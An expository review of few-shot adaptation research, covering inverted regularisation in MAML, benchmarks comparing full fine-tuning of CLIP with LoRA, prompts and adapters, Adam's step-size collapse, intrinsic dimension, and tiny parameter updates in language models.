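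For tasks from very different domains, another option is to choose the starting weights separately for each task. Topollai and Choromanska (2025), in *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, argue that a single shared model lacks the capacity to handle vastly different tasks. One method they improve, MMAML, uses a second network to turn the support set into a code $z$ and then into a vector $\tau$ that rescales the shared starting weights:

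$$\theta_0 = \tau(z) \odot \theta.$$

The inner loop then takes gradient steps from $\theta_0$. Topollai and Choromanska add a training loss that gives similar codes to two altered versions of one task and different codes to different tasks. They report better generalisation on Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets from several domains. This gives the learner access to more functions without having to reach them in a few gradient steps from one common starting point.

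### Reversing the penalty during training

Even if a restriction would help on a new task, it might not help while the outer loop is still training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Meta-learning with Inverted Regularization at Inner-level*, deliberately make the training tasks harder to learn. In their main theoretical example, the inner step is

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_S(f_\theta)+\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\Big) = (1-\alpha\delta)\,\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_S(f_\theta).$$

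Wang and colleagues use a negative $\delta$, which enlarges the weights, whereas a positive $\delta$ gives ordinary weight decay and shrinks them. They expect this to make the adapted networks generalise less well, so that the outer loop has to compensate by finding better starting weights. They remove the extra term on test tasks.

Their theorem bounds the gap between training error and error on new data for MAML with one inner step. With $T$ tasks, $n$ support and $n$ query examples available per task, and $K$ support examples in each inner step, the bound is

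$$\frac{2G^2(1+\alpha L)\big[1-\alpha\mu-\alpha\delta+(2+\alpha L-\alpha\delta)\alpha LK\big]}{Tn}\left[\frac{1}{\alpha\rho G+(1-\alpha\mu-\alpha\delta)^2L}+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha L-\alpha\delta)^2\mu-\alpha\rho G}\right].$$

The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, with curvature between $\mu$ and $L$. Its gradients have length at most $G$, and $\rho$ limits how quickly its curvature changes. The proof also requires a sufficiently small outer step size and

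$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{2L}, \qquad \delta < \frac{1}{2\alpha}, \qquad \frac{\alpha\rho G}{\mu} < \Big(\frac12-\alpha L\Big)^2.$$

Under these conditions the bound rises with $\delta$, so a negative $\delta$ lowers it. For example, with $L=\mu=1$, $\rho=0$, $\alpha=0.25$ and $K=5$, changing $\delta$ from 0 to −0.1 lowers the bound by about 5%. A second bound covers the harm from training on an altered objective. Near $\delta=0$, this harm grows only with $\delta^2$, so a small enough negative $\delta$ lowers the total.

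A single weight shows where the improvement comes from. If its support loss is $\frac{c}{2}(\theta-a)^2$, the inner step gives

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha c-\alpha\delta)\,\theta+\alpha c\,a.$$

A negative $\delta$ makes the adapted weight depend more strongly on its starting value. The query loss therefore curves more sharply as the starting value changes, and replacing one training example moves the best starting value less. However, the losses of neural networks are not strongly convex. The theorem also compares upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a lower error.

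The result does not contradict the case for learned priors. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, which weakens their dependence on the starting point. iMAML's penalty instead pulls them towards the starting point and strengthens that dependence, which Rajeswaran and colleagues give as one reason for using it. The penalty would have no effect in the theorem's one-step setting, because its gradient is zero at the starting point. *On the Stability and Generalization of Meta-Learning* analyses gradient-descent and proximal inner loops in separate frameworks.

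### How much the reversal helps

Wang and colleagues compared penalties in the inner and outer loops on 5-way miniImageNet tasks. In one set of experiments, the penalties depended only on the size of the weights. In another, they also depended on the entropy of the network's predictions, which is high when the predictions are uncertain. In that second set, the reversed inner penalty encouraged overconfident predictions, while the ordinary outer penalty encouraged cautious ones. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

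| Penalty during training | Size only, 1-shot | Size only, 5-shot | Size and entropy, 1-shot | Size and entropy, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 65.4 | 49.6 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary inner | 49.3 | 64.8 | 48.1 | 64.3 |
| Reversed inner | 49.9 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Ordinary outer | 49.9 | 66.5 | 50.2 | 67.2 |
| Reversed inner and ordinary outer | 50.3 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 69.4 |

Used alone, the reversed inner penalty raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points, which is within the margins of error. The clearest evidence that it helps is in the last column, where adding it to the outer penalty raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.4%.

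The entropy term probably matters more than the term for weight size. The coefficient for size was only 0.0005, so even with an inner step size of 1, five steps would enlarge the weights by 0.25%. When the penalty used size alone, the gain from adding the reversed inner term to the outer one was within the margins of error.

Ordinary inner-loop constraints can also help, so Wang and colleagues' results do not show that every such constraint is harmful. *Towards Understanding Generalization in Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) penalises the angles between different tasks' updates to make the updates point in more similar directions. This raised MAML's accuracy on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks from 94.1% to 95.4%. Wang and colleagues' combined method raised it from 94.2% to 95.8% on the same type of task.

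*Accelerating Meta-Learning by Sharing Gradients* (2023) regularises the inner loop with gradients from related tasks. This made meta-training up to 134% faster, with comparable or better accuracy on new tasks. According to the paper, overfitting in the inner loop does not always harm the meta-learner, since the outer loop can still learn useful starting weights from it.

In regression, giving MAML more inner steps sometimes helped more than changing the penalty. Wang and colleagues used the same datasets as the PACOH experiments. On the coma scores, going from one inner step to three lowered MAML's error from 1.895 to 1.532, so PACOH no longer had the lower error. The combined penalties lowered MAML's error further, to 1.483. On the laser data, three steps lowered MAML's error from 0.730 to 0.535 and the penalties lowered it to 0.477, but PACOH's error was still lower.

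The gains were largest when the test data came from a different dataset than the training data. In the supplementary material, Wang and colleagues trained a version of MAML without second derivatives on ImageNet classes. Adding both penalties raised its accuracy from 38.2% to 40.5% on new ImageNet classes, from 42.6% to 51.6% on sketches and from 44.8% to 68.4% on Omniglot. They did not test the outer penalty alone here, so the improvement may not be due to the reversed inner penalty.

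Reversing the penalty during training changes how the outer loop finds the starting weights, so a designer could still restrict the learner at test time by freezing layers or using a context vector. Wang and colleagues did not test such combinations. They applied the method to MAML and to MAML++, an improved version. With it, MAML++ reached 53.3% on 1-shot and 71.7% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks. In the same comparison, MetaOptNet, which adapts only the head, reached 53.2% and 69.5%.

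## Does full fine-tuning of a pretrained vision model overfit on a few examples?

Most of the methods so far meta-train a small network on many small tasks. A designer can instead start from a large network pretrained on hundreds of millions of images and fine-tune it on the support set alone. Full fine-tuning seems likely to overfit because it changes every weight. A one-shot task with 47 classes has 47 support images, and the model in many of these studies has more than 120 million weights.

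That model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a lily". CLIP chooses the class whose phrase has the vector most similar to the picture's, so it can attempt a new task without any training on that task. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

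Many researchers believed that fine-tuning all of CLIP on a few examples could only do harm, and the usual advice was to keep its weights frozen and train something small. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) collects statements of this belief, including one by Kaiyang Zhou and colleagues that "fine-tuning the image encoder does not work well in low-shot regimes".

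### The small alternatives

Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, sort parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods by what they train. The main ones here are these, together with the simpler linear probe:

- A linear probe trains only a new output layer on frozen features.
- BitFit trains only the biases that the network already has.
- Adapters are small trainable modules inside a frozen network. Task-specific adapters (TSA), which Wei-Hong Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, attach such modules to many layers and fit them from scratch on each support set.
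- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a trainable change to a frozen weight matrix $W$, in the form of a product of two thin matrices.
- Learned prompts replace the words around a class name with trainable vectors. Context optimisation (CoOp), the method of Zhou and colleagues, is the best known.

With LoRA, a layer computes

$$h = Wx + \gamma BAx,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. $B$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves as before. For a 768 × 768 matrix and $r = 2$, LoRA trains 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824. After training, the designer can add $\gamma BA$ to $W$, so the adapted network runs as fast as the original.

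CoOp gives the text encoder the input

$$(v_1, \dots, v_M, [\text{class name}])$$

and trains $v_1$ to $v_M$. Sixteen vectors of 512 numbers each make 8,192 trainable numbers in all. Together they form a context vector. Visual prompt tuning (VPT) adds such vectors to the image encoder.

### FewTrans: ten datasets and many settings

*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on a new benchmark, FewTrans. It draws 600 tasks from each of ten datasets, including textures, satellite images, sketches, fungi and diseased leaves. Each task has 2 to 15 classes and at most ten training images per class.

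Many earlier comparisons used only a few tasks, and many chose their learning rates using extra labelled images that a real few-shot user would not have. Either practice can change which method scores highest. On one-shot satellite tasks, the accuracy of one fine-tuned model ranged from below 50% to above 80%, depending on which training images were drawn. Across ten such tasks, the best learning rate for the pretrained weights varied by a factor of 25.

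FewTrans therefore adapts the model once for every combination in a grid of learning rates and training lengths, then averages the class scores of the $N$ resulting classifiers:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x).$$

On one-shot satellite tasks, single settings scored between 42% and 71%, while the averages scored 70% to 71%. Averaging lowers the accuracy of a method that works only in a narrow range of settings, and a user who cannot tune the method would also get lower accuracy.

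Averaging can also hide overfitting in the benchmark, because if several classifiers overfit in different ways, their average cancels some of the errors. On aircraft, an average reached 63.4%, while the best single setting reached 61.9%. A single fully fine-tuned network could therefore overfit more than the FewTrans scores suggest, although the benchmark applies the same averaging to every method.

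The first comparison uses only CLIP's image encoder, with a new output layer for each task. SSF, one of the methods in the table, trains a scale and a shift for each feature, much like CAVIA's FiLM layers. AdaptFormer is a type of adapter.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 77.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.0 |
| LoRA | 81.2 |
| BitFit | 81.2 |
| SSF | 81.4 |
| Adapter | 81.4 |
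| AdaptFormer | 81.7 |
| VPT | 82.1 |
| TSA | 82.3 |

Full fine-tuning beats the linear probe on all ten datasets. Its lead is only 0.4 points on flowers but about 8 points on diseased leaves and on Quick Draw, a set of simple black-and-white drawings. If changing the pretrained weights mainly caused overfitting, the linear probe should have done better on at least one of them.

Every PEFT method matches or beats full fine-tuning, but most of the differences are small. TSA's lead of 1.3 points is probably real for these datasets. Luo and colleagues point out that the margins of error overlap, at about 1.0 point each, but that figure is the average of the ten datasets' separate margins. The margin for the ten-dataset average should be about 0.3 points if the errors are independent. Nearly half of the lead comes from fungi, where TSA scored 64.5% and full fine-tuning 58.9%.

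### Seen and unseen classes

The second comparison uses both of CLIP's encoders. Because CLIP matches images to class names, it can also sort images into classes that were absent from the support set. Luo and colleagues adapted CLIP on one group of classes, then tested it on new images of those classes and on classes left out of the adaptation. KgCoOp and ProGrad are versions of CoOp that keep the learned prompt closer to hand-written prompts. CoCoOp lets the prompt depend on the image, and MaPLe learns prompts for both encoders.

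| Method | Training classes (%) | Unseen classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.1 | 69.3 |
| CoOp | 80.1 | 66.8 |
| ProGrad | 80.2 | 67.6 |
| VPT | 80.5 | 67.8 |
| MaPLe | 81.1 | 68.1 |
| KgCoOp | 81.2 | 68.7 |
| CoCoOp | 81.5 | 64.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.7 | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuning the image encoder | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuning the text encoder | 83.8 | 71.2 |

In FewTrans, all six prompt methods made CLIP worse on unseen classes than it was before training, while full fine-tuning made it 2.0 points better. CoOp, a prompt method, adjusts only a few thousand parameters, yet it specialises more to its training classes than full fine-tuning, which adjusts over a hundred million. This is the clearest result in FewTrans against judging overfitting by the number of trained parameters.

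Fine-tuning only the text encoder did best on the training classes, so restricting what is tuned can still help. More than two-thirds of its lead over full fine-tuning comes from fungi, where it scored 62.5% against 54.8%. Many fungi in that dataset have Latin names that rarely appeared in CLIP's training data, so the text vectors needed the most correction. On satellite images, fine-tuning the image encoder did better, at 89.9% against 85.6%. As with control policies and physical systems, the best part to adapt depends on what is new about the task.

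### An overstated claim for full fine-tuning

Luo and colleagues' tables do not support their claim, made at the start of their analysis, that full fine-tuning "consistently outperforms" PEFT methods. Full fine-tuning beats the prompt methods when both encoders are in use, but that comparison leaves out LoRA, BitFit and adapters. In the comparison that includes them, full fine-tuning ranks second to last.

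LoRA also did better in Luo and colleagues' own paired test, scoring 77.7% against 76.8% for full fine-tuning, a lead of 0.85 points. It was significantly better on four datasets, and the other six showed no significant difference. They call the overall effect negligible in practice, which is reasonable for a gap of this size.

The paper describes this as a test over 6,000 tasks, but the published statistics fit about 500. In a paired test, the $t$ statistic equals the effect size $d$ times $\sqrt{n}$. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the effect size is 0.55 and the p-value is 0.0003, which corresponds to a $t$ of about 3.9 and so to about 50 tasks. With 600 tasks, $t$ would be above 13 and the p-value far smaller. Most of the other rows also imply about 50 tasks each. The scores also differ from those in the main comparison. Full fine-tuning reaches 69.2% on satellite images in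 this test and 87.6% in the main comparison. LoRA's small lead is still evidence, but it comes from fewer tasks and a different set-up.

The choice of pretrained model mattered much more than the choice of method. With full fine-tuning, average accuracy ranged from 68.9% for an older network trained on about a million ImageNet photographs to 85.3% for DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without labels.

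### From 8.8% to 67.7% by changing the optimiser

Mrabah and colleagues attribute full fine-tuning's bad reputation to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on 11 datasets with 1 to 16 examples per class. Each task included all the classes of its dataset, up to 1,000 for ImageNet. They used the same learning rate, 0.0001, and 30 passes through the support set for both plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the popular optimiser Adam. The table gives average accuracies in per cent for the smallest model, ViT-B/32, which scored 60.2% without fine-tuning.

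| Examples per class | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 67.7 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 73.2 |
| 8 | 24.8 | 75.8 |
| 16 | 35.0 | 79.1 |

Fine-tuning with Adam erased most of what CLIP had learned in pretraining, and even with 16 examples per class, accuracy stayed below its level before fine-tuning. SGD improved accuracy from one example per class onward. The largest model scored 71.3% before fine-tuning, 18.1% after one-shot fine-tuning with Adam and 78.3% with SGD.

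Adding weight decay to Adam made almost no difference, but even the strongest decay tested shrank the weights by only one part in 100,000 per step.

### What goes wrong in Adam

SGD subtracts the gradient times the learning rate $\eta$. Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each weight's gradients and another, $\hat v$, of their squares, known as the second moment. Its step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon},$$

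where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. The division is meant to slow down weights whose gradients are erratic. Suppose that, over many batches from a large dataset, a weight's gradient averages 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Then $\hat v$ is about 10 and the weight moves by about $0.32\eta$ per step. If the support set fits into a single batch, the gradient might be 1 every time. The second moment is then 1 and the weight moves by $\eta$, three times as far, because the optimiser has never seen the variation that should have slowed it.

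Mrabah and colleagues measured this effect with two encoders on three datasets, using one example per class. Before any training, the support set gave a smaller second moment than the full training data in all six cases. The resulting Adam step was about three times too long.

Mrabah and colleagues also report that the second moment shrinks more than the gradient during training, by a further factor of up to 71. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second moment averages squared gradients. If the gradient falls tenfold, we would expect the second moment to fall a hundredfold. Adam takes the square root before dividing, which undoes the difference, and they themselves note that these factors do not determine the step size.

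The more informative experiment changed only Adam's learning rate, so that its first step was as long as SGD's. Previously, Adam's first step had been 82 to 213 times as long as SGD's on the three datasets. Averaged over six datasets and all five numbers of examples, the change raised Adam's accuracy from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%. With SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, it raised Adam's accuracy from 38.9% to 76.6%, compared with 76.3% for SGD.

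This confirms that oversized steps cause the collapse, but the badly estimated second moment plays a smaller role than Mrabah and colleagues give it. An error of about three accounts for little of an excess of 82 to 213. Most of the excess arises because the same learning rate produces different step sizes in the two optimisers. In Adam's first step, $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 1 or −1 for nearly every weight, so even weights with small gradients move by the full $\eta$, whereas SGD moves them only slightly. The corrected version of Adam did as well as SGD even though it still took its second moment from the support set.

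It also resolves an apparent contradiction between the two papers, since Luo and colleagues got good results from full fine-tuning with Adam. In their one-shot experiments with a small DINOv2 model, the best average learning rates for the pretrained weights were between 0.000001 and 0.00002, 5 to 100 times lower than the 0.0001 that failed on CLIP. Mrabah and colleagues also found that lower learning rates, or a gradual warm-up, restored Adam's accuracy after 30 passes on their six datasets. Someone who applies a standard Adam learning rate to all the weights may therefore see accuracy collapse and blame the number of weights being trained.

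### Were the small methods tuned fairly?

Mrabah and colleagues go further and report that full fine-tuning with SGD beats the PEFT methods. The table shows averages over the 11 datasets for ViT-B/32 with eight examples per class. PiSSA is a version of LoRA that starts from the main directions of the pretrained matrices instead of random ones. SO and SAFT each train 0.1% of the weights at a time. SAFT chooses these weights once, from the first gradient, while SO chooses them again every ten steps. TIP-Adapter compares each query image with stored features of the support images.

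| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 60.2 |
| TIP-Adapter | 61.5 |
| CoOp | 72.1 |
| SAFT | 73.0 |
| BitFit | 73.3 |
| LoRA | 74.7 |
| PiSSA | 75.1 |
| SO | 75.2 |
| Full fine-tuning with SGD | 75.8 |

The best PEFT methods were within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning, and the typical spread between SGD runs on a single dataset was 0.8 points. So the ranking of the top methods depends on how well each one was set up.

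Each method used one fixed setting for all datasets, and some of those settings look poor. TIP-Adapter, for example, gained only 1.3 points from eight examples per class. Zanella and Ben Ayed had already warned that such adapters depend heavily on settings that users normally tune separately for each dataset.

LoRA probably had too little training on the smaller datasets in the SGD study. Zanella and Ben Ayed trained LoRA for 500 steps per example in each class, or 4,000 steps with eight examples per class, at a learning rate of 0.0002. The SGD study used half that learning rate, and its number of steps depended on the size of the support set. The satellite dataset has ten classes, so its 80 images fill two batches, and 30 passes over them take 60 steps. LoRA scored 81.0% on this dataset and full fine-tuning scored 86.2%, a gap that accounts for over two-fifths of LoRA's total shortfall across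 the 11 datasets.

Too few steps cannot be the whole explanation, because LoRA trained for about 3,750 steps on ImageNet in the SGD study and still trailed, with 63.4% against 67.3%. On aircraft, LoRA was ahead, with 32.5% against 29.1%.

The optimisers also differed in this comparison, with LoRA, PiSSA and BitFit using Adam and full fine-tuning using the optimiser that suited it at the chosen learning rate. Tuning the optimiser and training length separately for each method could easily change the order of the top four. FewTrans came closer to doing this, because it centred each method's search grid on settings that had worked for that method on a separate dataset, and PEFT had a slight lead in its results. Together, the two papers provide good evidence that full fine-tuning can keep up with PEFT, but poor evidence that it is better.

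PEFT still saves memory. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the weights, gradients and optimiser state take up 476 megabytes with rank-2 LoRA, 936 with full fine-tuning by SGD and 1,872 with full fine-tuning by Adam. LoRA saved little time on a 16-shot scene-recognition task, taking 19 minutes compared with 20 for full fine-tuning with SGD, because both have to pass gradients back through the whole network. CoOp took 78 minutes because it trains for longer.

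### Sparse and low-rank updates

SO comes from a 2025 paper by the same three researchers and Nicolas Richet, *Sparsity Outperforms Low-Rank Projections in Few-Shot Adaptation*. LoRA can change every entry of a matrix, but only together in a few patterns, whereas a sparse update changes a small number of entries independently. With the settings in the table, SO trains about 123,000 weights at a time and LoRA about 492,000.

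The newer results support that title only in part. With eight examples per class, SO leads LoRA by 0.5 points and PiSSA by 0.1, while SAFT trails both low-rank methods. With four examples, PiSSA scores 72.3%, SO 71.5% and LoRA 70.8%. PiSSA's advantage comes mostly from the satellite images, where it scores 82.3% and SO 70.7%. The two sparse methods differ more from each other than the best sparse method does from the best low-rank one, so which weights are updated seems to matter more than whether the update is sparse or low-rank.

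### How far the weights move

Luo and colleagues measured the distance between the pretrained and adapted weights in each of a network's 12 blocks. Full fine-tuning moved a block by 0.01 to 0.07, while LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, moved it by 0.4 to 1.0.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$. When LoRA training begins, $B$ is zero and only $B$ has a gradient. Apart from constant factors, one SGD step changes $W$ by

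$$-\eta\, G A^\top A.$$

This is the full gradient step projected onto $r$ random directions out of $d$, and on average it keeps a fraction $r/d$ of the gradient's squared length. To reduce the loss by the same small amount, LoRA therefore has to move $W$ about $\sqrt{d/r}$ times as far, or about 20 times for $d = 768$ and $r = 2$. This is only a rough guide, because real training takes many steps, usually with Adam, and $A$ soon adapts too.

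Mrabah and colleagues measured movement differently, as the length of the first step relative to the size of the weights, but the two sets of figures can be connected. If Adam moves every weight by 0.0001, a block of CLIP's image encoder, which has 7.1 million weights, moves by 0.27 in one step. That is more than Luo and colleagues found over a whole run of full fine-tuning. In both papers, full fine-tuning worked when the weights stayed close to their pretrained values.

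Luo and colleagues suggest that moving the weights further, as LoRA does, may take a network into regions where it overfits more easily. Their accuracy figures show no sign of this, since LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning. Distance in weights is also a poor guide to how much the network's behaviour changes. They compared features before and after adaptation and found that full fine-tuning changed those in the last few layers more than LoRA did, despite moving the weights less.

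LoRA trains hundreds of times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning but moves farther from the pretrained model. The two are nearly equal in accuracy, much as MAML was hardly behind CAVIA at image completion. Neither parameter count nor distance predicts overfitting without the other details of training. One-shot training on the texture dataset takes 30 steps, so SGD's total change is a sum of 30 gradients. Full fine-tuning may adjust 120 million weights, but in 30 steps it can reach only a small part of what they could express.

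### Signs of mild overfitting

Full fine-tuning with SGD still overfits a little. Mrabah and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line from CLIP's pretrained weights to the weights after one-shot training. On satellite images and pet breeds, the test loss was lowest 85% to 87% of the way along. On textures, it was lowest at 70%, so the last 30% of the movement made the network fit the support set better and new images worse. A slightly stronger pull towards the pretrained weights would have helped on textures.

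The distance between two networks trained on different support sets for the same task was 1.05 to 1.20 times their average distance from the pretrained model. If both had moved equally far from that model, the cosine of the angle between their movements was between 0.28 and 0.45. Unrelated movements in a space of this size would have a cosine near zero. A substantial part of what SGD changed was therefore common to both support sets, and the rest depended on which images were in each.

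## How little of a language model needs to change for a new task?

Besides asking whether full fine-tuning overfits, researchers who adapt language models have asked how few numbers they need to adjust at all. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, put a figure on it, using a method from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). They write the model's weights as

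$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $z$ is a vector of $d$ trainable numbers that start at zero. Every weight can change, but only in $d$ random combinations. They train with many values of $d$ and note the smallest one that reaches 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. This is the task's intrinsic dimension for that model.

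The table gives their estimates for four language models from 2018 and 2019. In both tasks, the model judges whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 sentence pairs for training, and QQP has 363,000 question pairs.

| Model | Weights (millions) | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 896 | 896 |
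| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 207 | 774 |

The 90% threshold is lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 90% on MRPC, the target is 81%, and always answering "yes" gets about two-thirds of the pairs right. Random directions are a crude choice, though, and better-chosen ones might need fewer numbers. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that such an estimate depends on the tolerance and the optimiser.

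### Why larger models need fewer directions

In a toy problem from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, a model has 1,000 weights and solves its task whenever the weights satisfy ten linear equations. The solutions form a flat set of 990 dimensions. A random subspace generally meets that set if it has at least ten dimensions, and training succeeded in subspaces of that size. The intrinsic dimension is therefore closer to the number of conditions a task places on the weights than to the number of weights.

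Pretraining seems to reduce the number of values that must be learned for a new task. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. It kept falling, even though pretraining never used those tasks. Harder tasks had a higher intrinsic dimension. They regard pretraining as learning a way to compress language tasks. With RoBERTa-large as the shared part, 207 numbers, less than a kilobyte, are enough to describe a passable solution to MRPC. A larger model can store more of what tasks have in common, which leaves less to specify for each one.

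Across many different published models, the intrinsic dimension of MRPC fell as the number of weights rose. These models also differed in pretraining. Training one design at many sizes would have isolated the effect of size, but it was too expensive.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also give a bound in which the gap between training error and test error is of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/m}$$

for $m$ examples, however many weights the model has. With $d = 207$ and MRPC's 3,700 pairs, this is 0.24 before constants. With 16 examples it is 3.6, which guarantees nothing. The bound also covers only training inside the random subspace, and they did not prove that ordinary fine-tuning stays in anything similar. Nor do the measurements show that the restriction improves accuracy, because the intrinsic dimension is by definition a size at which the restricted learner may still do somewhat worse than full fine-tuning.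 On sine waves, too, random subspaces gave no advantage.

### Thirteen parameters

LoRA, the low-rank method from the previous section, trains about three million numbers in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model even at rank 1, its smallest setting. In 2025 John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported, in *LoRA Without Regret*, that rank 1 can be enough to match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix $W$ to

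$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

The frozen matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the two strongest directions of $W$, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which many matrices across the network can share.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. The model attempted each problem four times in each of three passes, and the training rewarded correct answers. Training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

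The starting figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere lists the untrained model at 88.2%, a score from an earlier study. Measured from that score, the gain would be less than four points, so some of the 15 points may come from differences in prompting or answer format. A second experiment is more convincing. Training 13 numbers on 8,523 harder problems raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training 196 numbers raised it to 53.2%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%.

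A tiny update can be enough, but this is not evidence that tiny updates generalise better from few examples. The GSM8K run had 577 problems per trained parameter and used about 90,000 graded attempts. Morris and colleagues did not test how the result changes with fewer problems. Extra parameters also did no visible harm, since accuracy kept rising until the update reached about two megabytes.

Supervised training on worked solutions was much less successful at this size. It reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from worked solutions has to imitate every word, including incidental details, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Few-shot learning from worked examples would have the same difficulty.

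The 13 trained numbers probably hold little mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already has that knowledge and that training changes its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Larger Qwen models needed smaller updates to come within 5% of their best score, which matches the trend in intrinsic dimension.

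### Learning from 100 to 1,000 labels

Jukić and Šnajder (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Language Model Tuning with Active Learning in Low-Resource Settings*, compared full fine-tuning with four methods that train fewer parameters, using 100 to 1,000 labelled examples. They tested BERT on four text classification tasks: telling subjective from objective sentences, sorting questions into six types, judging sentiment and sorting news by topic. Of the four methods, prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors to every layer's attention, and UniPELT combines prefixes, adapters and LoRA. The table gives the area under each learning curve, averaged over five random seeds. This area is roughly the average F1 score across all the training set sizes.

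| Method | Subjectivity | Question type | Sentiment | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.928 | 0.810 | 0.787 | 0.860 |
| LoRA | 0.929 | 0.750 | 0.798 | 0.860 |
| Adapter | 0.926 | 0.804 | 0.800 | 0.871 |
| Prefix-tuning | 0.936 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.875 |
| UniPELT | 0.934 | 0.877 | 0.836 | 0.875 |

Prefix-tuning and UniPELT beat full fine-tuning on all four tasks by statistically significant margins. The margins were widest with 100 to 300 labels, peaking at 100, as we would expect if full fine-tuning overfits. Jukić's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, reports the same results, so the two publications count as one experiment.

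The number of trained parameters does not explain the ranking. A small network generates the prefixes during training, and with the settings Jukić and Šnajder list, its last layer alone has about 9.4 million weights. LoRA trains about one million parameters, yet it was significantly worse than full fine-tuning at classifying questions.

Full fine-tuning used a fixed learning rate of 0.00002, and all the smaller methods used 0.0001. The first is a normal rate for BERT, so full fine-tuning probably did not take the oversized steps that ruined CLIP under Adam. But the paper reports no search over learning rates for any method, and a search could narrow or widen the gaps between methods.

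After extra pretraining on unlabelled text from each task, the best small method's lead over full fine-tuning grew from 0.067 to 0.078 on question types and from 0.060 to 0.079 on sentiment. When Jukić and Šnajder say that full fine-tuning becomes comparable after such pretraining, they mean comparable in how much it gains from choosing informative examples to label. They also found that UniPELT left the features of BERT's first eight layers closer to their pretrained state than full fine-tuning did. They think this protects general knowledge of language, but have not tested whether it causes the better scores.

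### Tuning one kind of bias

A much smaller learner comes from Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025), in *BEFT*. In a transformer's attention layer, each position in the text has a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. Comparing one position's query with every key gives a set of weights $a_j$ that sum to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. BEFT trains only the biases of the values, about 9,200 numbers or 0.01% of BERT-base. If $b$ is the change in bias, then

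$$\sum_j a_j\,(v_j + b) = \sum_j a_j v_j + b,$$

so each layer's output shifts by a constant that training can set freely. This is close to what CAVIA's context vector does to the first layer of a network. A change in the *key* biases has no such effect. It adds the same amount to all of a query's comparison scores, and the weights depend only on the differences between them.

The experiments match the algebra. Huang and colleagues separately tuned the query, key and value biases in OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task. The three sets of biases have the same number of parameters. Accuracy was 93.1% with value biases, 72.7% with query biases and 53.5% with key biases, which was also the model's score before tuning.

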